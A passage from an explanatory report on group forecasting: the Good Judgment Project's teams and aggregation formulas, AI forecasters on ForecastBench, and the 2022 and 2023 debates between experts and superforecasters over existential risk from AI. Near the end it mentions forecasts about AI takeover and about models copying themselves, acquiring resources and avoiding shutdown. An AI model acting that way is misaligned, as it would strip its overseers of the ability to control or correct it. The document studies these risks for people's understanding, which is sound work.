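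Within each of these arrangements, some people received no training and others took one of two 45-minute courses. The more effective course, on probability, taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average existing estimates, and watch for overconfidence. This made nine combinations, with about 177 people in each.

Team members were more accurate than people who saw only numbers, who were more accurate than people who saw nothing. The table shows average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures to match the scale used so far. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.25.

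| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | | | |
| Alone, untrained | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Saw others' numbers, untrained | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| Saw others' numbers, probability training | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| Team, untrained | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| Team, probability training | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.095 |
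| **Year 2** | | | |
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks of the first year, training alone reduced the score from 0.200 to 0.180, teamwork alone to 0.165, and the two together to 0.150. Trained people and team members were still more accurate after the researchers accounted for their forecasting later or updating more often.

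These are averages of individual scores, which can improve just because people converge. But Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, in *The Good Judgment Project*, compared collective forecasts and found that teams also beat the averaged forecasts of people working alone, so convergence doesn't explain the whole gain.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from conversation, because team members also learned how to explain their forecasts and criticise each other constructively, and they competed for a team score. The evidence is also less precise than the sample size suggests. The significance tests treat each person as independent, but teammates influenced each other, and 177 people in teams of 25 make only about seven teams.

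### The best forecasters, working together

After the first year, the researchers took the five best forecasters from each of 12 experimental conditions, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them into five teams of 12. In the second year, the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average that year or the next, as they should have if the forecasters had mostly been lucky (Mellers et al., 2015, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*).

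Superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions instead of 61. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness helped predict it.

A team of excellent forecasters should do well even if its members never speak. To find out whether joining such a team made people better, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, compared people who had just qualified for an invitation with people who had just missed it. The two groups had nearly the same first-year scores, so a jump in second-year accuracy at the cutoff would suggest that the invitation had helped. Accuracy did jump there, by about a quarter of a standard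 deviation. The comparison includes people who declined, so it isn't distorted by the keenest people being more likely to accept.

Horowitz and colleagues attribute the jump to teamwork. That is plausible, but invited forecasters also got a flattering title and better teammates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. In Horowitz and colleagues' data from the second and third years, ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals.

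### What laboratory groups lack

Most of the laboratory groups in earlier sections met only once, whereas the tournament teams worked together for months. The teams received a score whenever a question closed, and members could see how accurate each teammate had been. Members used usernames and had no appointed leader, which made it harder for anyone to dominate through their job or reputation.

Team members also never had to agree. Suppose most of a team puts the chance of a ceasefire at 60%, but one member thinks it is 20%. That member can enter 20% and explain why. If there is no ceasefire, the member scores 0.04 and the others score 0.36, and everyone has some reason to listen more carefully next time. If the team had been required to reach consensus, it might have dropped the 20% forecast before anyone learned that it was the better one.

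A single surprise can still reverse the usual ranking. One first-year question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate for comparable periods, and lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.655.

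The project didn't randomly vary all these features, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Horowitz and colleagues analysed what team members wrote and found that the more cooperative teams, and those that reasoned more explicitly about probabilities, were more accurate. But this may be because good forecasters tend to write that way.

### Combining the forecasts

The project then had to combine hundreds of individual forecasts into one. The simplest options are the mean and the median. If the evidence supports 90%, a forecaster can be at most ten points too high but up to 90 points too low, so errors tend to pull the mean towards 50%. If three people say 75%, 90% and 96%, for example, their mean is 87% but their median is 90%.

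*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the more elaborate formula the project used in its fourth year. The formula first discarded old forecasts, keeping only the most recent 20% for ordinary teams, and then gave more weight to people with good records. The most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of one with median accuracy.

For example, suppose the best forecaster says 80% and four people of median accuracy say 50%. The plain mean is 56%. If the best forecaster gets a weight of 16 and the others get 1 each, the average is 74%.

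The last step was extremizing:

extremized forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average and a controls how far it moves from 50%. For ordinary teams the project set a at 1.5, which raises the 74% to 83%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, justify this step in two ways. The first is that the mean is pulled towards the middle. The second, which also applies to the median, is that people who know they lack some of the evidence forecast cautiously, although the group as a whole may have much of the evidence each person lacks.

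Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 questions from the first year. Extremizing reduced the Brier score of the mean forecast by 21% among people who rated themselves more expert on a question and by 29% among the rest. The best values of a were 2.43 and 3.08, respectively. These results probably overstate the gains somewhat, because they chose a using the same questions on which they measured the improvement. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and extremizing would therefore have made it worse.

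### When extremizing goes the wrong way

The three experts on the failing company each said 25%. If a is 1, the formula leaves their average alone. If a is 2, it gives

0.25² / (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.0625 / 0.625 = 10%

But their combined evidence supported 75%, so the formula moved the forecast 15 points in the wrong direction. Because only 10% of such companies fail, the experts' 25% reflected evidence that this one would fail. The formula assumes that someone with no evidence would say 50%, so it treated 25% as evidence that the company would survive.

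*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore recommends defining extremizing as a move away from the base rate. One way to do this is to work with odds:

new odds = base-rate odds × (forecast odds ÷ base-rate odds)ᵃ

For the company, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9 and the forecast odds are 1 to 3, three times as high. If a is 2, the new odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. If a is 3, they are 3 to 1, or 75%, which is correct here because three people have independent findings of equal strength. If all three had read the same accounts, the correct value of a would be 1.

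Sometimes an average should be made less extreme. The method in the same paper moved averages towards the base rate in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset, and much more often when individual forecasts were on both sides of the base rate.

Discussion should reduce the need for extremizing, because people who have shared their evidence have already included each other's evidence in their forecasts. If the three experts tell each other what they know, each should say 75%. Extremizing that average with a = 2 would count the same findings again and produce 90%.

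The tournament data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Atanasov and colleagues give extremizing values of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecaster teams, well below the 2.43 and 3.08 that Baron and colleagues found for means in the first year. But the project weighted the team forecasts by past accuracy as well as recency, while Baron and colleagues weighted theirs only by recency, which could also explain the lower values. Superforecasters may need less extremizing because they share more information, or because each of them knows more to begin with.

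### Teams against prediction markets

A prediction market combines judgments without requiring anyone to explain them. In the project's markets, a contract paid 100 units of play money if an event happened and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 30 implied a probability of about 30%. Someone who thought the probability was 50% could expect to profit by buying, which would push the price up. Other traders could see the higher price but not the buyer's reasons.

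*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared prediction markets with polls that asked people to state probabilities, using more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But team forecasts were more accurate than market prices when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, then adjusted the combined result. The teams' lead was largest early on in questions that stayed open for a long time.

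That market may have been a weak benchmark, because its traders had to find someone to take the other side of each bet. In a later design, a computer program accepted every trade and moved the price after each purchase. For example, buying 100 contracts at a starting price of 50 would push the price to about 60. Atanasov and colleagues found this design more accurate, particularly when few people were trading.

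They then compared it with teams on 136 questions in the fourth year. The scores below are again halved, and the teams' forecasts were combined using the full formula.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Teams | 0.102 | 0.078 |

The teams' lead over the markets could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The elite forecasters' lead over the ordinary crowds was much clearer, although those crowds were more than three times as large. A plain average of the elite teams' forecasts beat the full formula applied to ordinary teams, so choosing good forecasters mattered more than using a more elaborate formula to combine their forecasts.

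The elite traders worked independently, yet did about as well as the elite teams. This suggests that excellent forecasters may not need to discuss a question if they can see and bet against each other's prices. The comparison is imperfect, because some forecasters chose their own method and the researchers assigned most of the others based on what they had done before.

Organisers can use both methods together. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining people's stated probabilities with market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

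The project's best-known comparison is with professional analysts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* repeats the claim that the project beat an intelligence-community prediction market by 25% or 30%, even though the market's traders had classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* argues that people often misread this as showing that superforecasters are 30% better than analysts. Part of the difference came from comparing the project's best formula with a market, so the result doesn't measure the skill of either group alone.

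### Warning signs in the comments

Public forecasting sites record people's comments as well as their predictions. *When Crowds Fail*, a preprint, uses data from one such site to test whether features of the discussion can predict the crowd's accuracy. A model with 14 features explained 28.6% of the variation in accuracy on data not used to build it.

Crowds made larger errors when there were more comments per prediction, when the language was more informal (with more swearing, religious references and hesitations), and when people used more exclamation marks. Their errors were slightly smaller when the language expressed anxiety or detachment.

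In the tournament teams, by contrast, members who commented more were more accurate, although the correlations were weak (−0.19 and −0.22 with the Brier score). The two results are compatible because a conscientious member may both comment more and forecast better, while a difficult or controversial question may attract more comments and less accurate forecasts. Exclamation marks may likewise be a sign of a hard question rather than a cause of error. Even so, an organiser who sees a long, heated exchange and few revised forecasts has some reason to check the result more carefully.

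### AI systems catch up

Superforecasters are no longer clearly the most accurate forecasters on short-term questions. ForecastBench compares them with AI systems on questions generated from data such as economic statistics and on questions taken from prediction platforms. By the summer of 2026, several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' scores, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which more often concern unusual events without a long data series.

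The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for the test in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026. Until it has those results, it is fair to describe superforecasters and AI as "about equal", and the institute says the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

Cassi's system works rather like a well-organised panel. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces a final probability. An organiser could use a system like this to prepare a panel's briefing or to provide an extra forecast. But good results on ForecastBench don't show that AI systems can forecast their own effects on society in 2050.

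### From next year to 2050

The same doubt applies to people. Questions in the tournament's first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for much more than a year. Forecasters could therefore learn from dozens of results, which nobody forecasting the effects of AI in 2050 can do.

Teams also benefited from news that arrived while a question was open. In all four comparisons in the first table between teams and people working alone with the same training, the teams' lead was larger in the last week than in the first. Teammates could share a report of a resignation or a collapsed negotiation so that everyone could update. A panel forecasting 2050 has to make its estimates long before that kind of late news arrives. Skill could still matter, since superforecasters were far ahead in the first week too, but even then the answer was usually only a few months away.

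Some of the tournament's methods don't require questions that resolve quickly. A panel on AI can take a short course in probability, keep its members' forecasts separate, and spend months exchanging reasons. It can't use the weighting formula in the same way, because giving one person 16 times as much weight as another for a good record on elections and ceasefires would assume that the skill carries over to forecasts decades ahead.

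Extremizing is riskier still. Suppose a panel's average probability of an AI catastrophe this century is 10%. With a at 2, the project's formula reduces it to about 1%. But if someone who knew nothing specific about AI would have said 1%, the panel's evidence has raised the probability, and the version of the formula that starts from that base rate gives 55%. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to calculate the base rate from, or a set of resolved questions to estimate a from. The organiser should report the 10% and the range of forecasts, and ask panellists what probability they started from and what evidence moved them.

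## Four months of debate on existential risk: the 2022 persuasion tournament

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters usually learned within months how accurate they had been. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which posed questions about threats to humanity's survival whose answers may not be known until 2100. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part (some summaries swap the two figures). The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others, but few participants changed their minds.

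Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its origins in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In 2021 he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group thought about these risks. Many people cited a single table of personal estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. In earlier forecasts, "AI risk" could mean anything from a nuisance to the end of humanity, so the organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

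Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions on subjects such as progress in AI.

### Who talked to whom

| Stage | Who worked together | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Gave separate forecasts and reasons before seeing anyone else's |
| 2 | Superforecasters with superforecasters, experts with experts | Discussed and revised |
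| 3 | Superforecasters and experts in the same teams | Discussed and revised again |
| 4 | The mixed teams, which now saw other teams' forecasts | Made final revisions |

The expert teams included people from different fields, so an AI specialist might spend the second stage with people who studied nuclear war or disease. Participants exchanged written comments rather than meeting, and produced more than five million words.

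The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, a method Karger and colleagues had recommended a few months earlier. Participants gave their own forecasts and earned money for separately predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say, so those with unusual views could report them and still earn money by predicting that others would disagree. The organisers also rewarded accuracy on shorter-run questions and gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

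According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out before the end of the tournament. That would leave about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, spread over several fields, or nearly two superforecasters for every expert in the final stages.

The tournament had no control group of similar forecasters who spent the four months working alone. The organisers surveyed members of the public, but these people were neither experts nor superforecasters, so comparing them with the participants can't show the effect of discussion.

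### An eightfold gap on AI

These are the groups' median forecasts at the end of the tournament. Except in the first row, "experts" means specialists in the subject of the question.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
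| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, by 2100 | 0.004% | About the same |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Year an advanced AI system will exist | 2046 | 2060 |
| Year AI will have written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks, but the two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, for which the past provides a reasonable base rate. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed in Astral Codex Ten that they also agreed on questions about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed most about events that have never happened.

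The two groups' forecast dates for advanced AI were only 14 years apart, so timing doesn't seem to explain the eightfold gap in their estimates of extinction risk. To test this, respondents to a survey after the tournament estimated the risk supposing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. This reduced the ratio between the groups from about nine to six, so most of their disagreement must be about what happens after AGI arrives, such as whether people would give such systems power and whether the systems would share human values.

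The comparison is rough because the survey didn't define extinction in detail. Forecasts of when AI will arrive also depended heavily on how AI was defined. The superforecasters expected "advanced AI", defined by a list of abilities, by 2060, but in the later survey they gave only a 13% chance that AI would be a full and cheap substitute for human labour by 2070.

The two groups were similarly split on the question about economic growth, which didn't involve anyone's death. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years. The experts' 25% means odds of 1 to 3, while the superforecasters' 2–3% means odds between about 1 to 49 and 1 to 32, so the experts' odds were 11 to 16 times as high. This gap was wider than the one on extinction. Karger thinks both groups expected AI to become very capable, but the superforecasters expected companies and governments to adopt it gradually and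 under regulation.

The choice of average also matters a great deal when probabilities are this small. The superforecasters' final median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but one of them had initially said 21.9%. Averaging that one answer with 88 zeros gives about 0.25%, roughly 2,500 times the median. The institute reported medians, which keep one person from determining the result but also hide that a few superforecasters were very worried.

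### Convergence, polarization or herding?

The organisers had expected the participants' views to converge, but their views on extinction caused by AI did not. In a retrospective with the institute, Morris writes that people disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the beginning on the questions that had divided them most. Even the most active participants mostly kept their views.

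Polarization would have widened the gap between the groups, most likely in the second stage, which the superforecasters spent with other people who doubted that AI was very dangerous. The expert teams were less like-minded because they mixed fields. The overall gap was about as large after all four stages as before, so there is no sign of lasting polarization between the groups. But the gap could have widened in the second stage and narrowed again once the groups mixed. Detecting that would require following the same people from stage to stage. A group's median can also stay the same while some members become more worried and others less so.

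The two groups also did not herd by copying each other until they agreed. Some herding may have happened inside teams. One participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into the steps of a published calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Forecasts made this way look independent but share any mistake in those steps. The participant was unsure of the fraction, and this was only one group.

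The data can't show how the discussion affected the gap between the two groups' forecasts of economic growth. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had given early answers to the shorter-run questions, including the one on growth, to measure convergence, which he called a flaw in the project. The superforecasters may have become more sceptical during the discussion while the experts stayed at 25%, which would look like polarization on one side. Or the groups may have been just as far apart in June, in which case the discussion failed to bring them together. Their agreement on asteroids may also have existed before the discussion began.

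### Why the arguments didn't work

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this stalemate would be puzzling if participants had been methodically updating on evidence, as Bayesian agents would. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely because they wouldn't be proven wrong any time soon. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These believers also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run.

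Both findings have other possible explanations. Someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet *should* make extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. People who spend their time with others worried about AI may overestimate how common the worry is without reasoning badly about AI itself.

Careful reasoners can also hear all of each other's arguments and still disagree. Suppose someone in a mixed team makes an argument that is new to everybody and leads them all to double their odds of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate rises from 0.38% to about 0.76%, and the experts' rises from 3% to about 5.8%. The experts' estimate is still nearly eight times as high, and the gap in percentage points has almost doubled.

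An argument closes the gap only if one side has already taken it into account and the other hasn't. To bring the superforecasters to 3%, the experts would have needed to give them a new argument that raised the odds by a factor of eight, and they may not have had one. Much of the debate was about whether AI progress would continue and whether governments would regulate it well, which both sides could read about in the same places. A superforecaster who expects societies to handle new dangers sensibly and an expert who doesn't can study the same facts and still disagree.

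People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. This suggests that general outlook mattered, because the pattern would be less likely if their views on AI had depended only on what they knew about AI. If outlook did matter, a debate only about AI systems would leave much of the disagreement unaddressed.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of every risk. This may not support the lower estimates, because superforecasters did better on this measure by being better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come only from knowing their colleagues.

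### The first 38 results

Humanity's survival until 2100 would be very weak evidence about which group was right, because survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under an extinction forecast of 0.38% as under one of 3%. The institute therefore began with the short-run questions, and in September 2025 it published accuracy results for the 38 that had resolved.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

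The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. Some of this gain would have appeared even if nobody had talked.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group median probably beat the no-change formula, though the evidence was weak, and didn't beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well.

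The participants did badly on AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
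| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were less wrong, which is some evidence that they understood AI better. But the four results are closely related, since faster progress in language models would raise all of them, so they are closer to one test than to four.

The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. A general belief that technology advances quickly would have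 made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, leaving the two groups about even overall. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise describes the groups as about equally accurate, with both expecting too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to views of long-run risk, so giving extra weight to the most accurate people would not have reliably raised or lowered the panel's estimate of that risk.

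Many of the short-run questions were also poorly suited to showing who is right about 2100. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future while disagreeing sharply about extinction. If people who fear AI and people who don't expect the same thing in 2030, seeing it happen gives neither side a reason to change its mind. A more useful question would be a crux, meaning a question that the two sides expect to turn out differently and whose answer would change their view of the larger risk.

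### Why the tournament can't isolate discussion

To learn whether discussion made the forecasts more accurate, the institute would need to compare each group's first-stage and last-stage medians on questions that have since resolved. The shortage of early answers makes that hard. The two groups' near parity in accuracy doesn't show whether discussion helped, because both had been through the same discussions and each might have done better or worse without them.

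Even a clear improvement from June to October could have several causes. Participants had four months to read, reconsider and follow the news. People working alone might have improved as much, as did the control groups in some Delphi experiments, who only answered the questions twice.

Dropout could also have moved the medians, as it can in Delphi. The experts' median would have risen if those who found the risks implausible left sooner than the rest, and fallen if they stayed longer. Comparing the same people at each stage would remove this distortion, but dropout would still have changed whom those people talked to.

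The lack of movement on extinction is subject to the same limits. This tournament didn't persuade people, but another discussion of the same length might have, because participants in this one had to divide their attention among dozens of questions and often waited days for a reply.

### Complaints and replies

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, wrote that he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. In his account, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He says many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as the latest round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. The problem began to look solvable after he pointed that person to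 the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, and other teams may have had better experts, but his experience illustrates what the format made difficult. He could help once he knew the specific doubt behind a forecast, but he suspected that the forecaster had other doubts that never came up. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability, but the tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to work on at least 15. By his account, the discussion stages lasted nearly three months and had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks.

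Other participants found the work tiring and lonely. One commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They had a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates, many of whom seemed to have written their notes in a hurry, and thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another doubted that a comment thread could handle such complicated subjects and wanted to set up calls. Elsewhere, one participant said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion at all, and another had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent.

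The tournament shared Delphi's anonymity and written exchanges, and these complaints suggest that over several months both make it easy to stop replying.

The institute's main answer is that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, so low effort can't be the whole explanation. That is a fair point, but an active participant still needs others to argue back seriously. Someone who writes ten careful comments and gets two hasty replies hasn't had much of a debate.

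The recruitment of experts is a more serious worry. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. A specialist who thinks the risk is negligible also has little reason to spend four months debating it. The organisers acknowledged that the experts weren't representative of their fields. The 3% is therefore best read as the median of the AI specialists who took part, rather than of AI specialists in general.

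The wording of the questions may have affected the size of the estimates. In the survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected a much smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be a factor of ten, which is larger than the gap between the two groups.

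Alexander asked whether the forecasts were out of date, since the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. But when the institute asked a few of its forecasters again in May 2023, most didn't want to change their answers. He concluded that the disagreement was real and not a product of bad incentives or careless forecasters. After reading the results, he lowered his own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI only from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still far above either group's estimate.

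In response to the complaints about format, the organisers planned a different kind of debate. Morris describes exchanges where each side must show that it understands the other's argument before answering it, and both agree beforehand on short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views to look for such questions about AI alone.

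## Eight weeks on one disagreement: the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, these 22 people spent eight weeks on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a structured debate between opponents of the kind the organisers had planned after the 2022 tournament.

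Eleven participants formed the "skeptical" group. In the 2022 tournament they had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested the first candidates, and the organisers then searched more widely.

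Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Most of the remaining discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when it turned combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history and questioned specialists on AI risk in three one-hour sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Because the extra reading and sessions were for the sceptics, the study did more to test whether sceptics could be persuaded to worry than whether concerned participants could be reassured.

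### Small changes, often for outside reasons

| Probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six members of that group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

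Little of this movement was clearly due to the discussion. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said it was because people were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One of these three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news for eight weeks, and such a group might have become less worried too.

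The average of all 22 forecasts fell from 14.5% to 12.1%. This average depends on the organisers' decision to recruit 11 people from each side, so it isn't a useful collective estimate. If they had recruited 15 sceptics and 7 concerned participants, and each group's final average had been the same, the overall average would have been 7.9%.

The groups still disagreed when the question also covered catastrophes that many people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave a 1% chance.

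### Scoring a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone spent about ten minutes on each of 33 forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030, and about an hour on each of four more. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, using the rule that a person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later:

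current forecast = P(yes) × forecast if yes + P(no) × forecast if no

Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that, by 2030, several leading researchers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) will halve their estimates of the risk. If they do, she will lower hers to 6%. If they don't, she must raise it to 29.75%, because 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 29.75% = 25%.

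To score the question, the researchers measured how much uncertainty its answer would remove on average. One measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the person is certain.

| | Chance of this answer | Her forecast | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 25% | 0.811 |
| The researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 0.327 |
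| They don't | 80% | 29.75% | 0.878 |

Her expected uncertainty after learning the answer is 0.2 × 0.327 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.768. The question therefore removes about 5% of her uncertainty, compared with 100% for a crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe would happen. A yes would change her mind a lot, but she will probably get a no, which would leave her slightly more uncertain than before.

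The median concerned participant's best question removed 5.3% of their uncertainty, and the median sceptic's removed 9.5%. These figures are probably too high, because picking each person's top score from a long list of mostly ten-minute guesses favours scores inflated by error. No single question resolving by 2030 did as well across a whole group, with the highest median scores being 2.4% for the concerned group and 1.15% for the sceptics.

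### Why the best crux closes only 5% of the gap

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also calculated how far apart each pair would be once they knew the answer. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown while operating in the outside world. For the median pair, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

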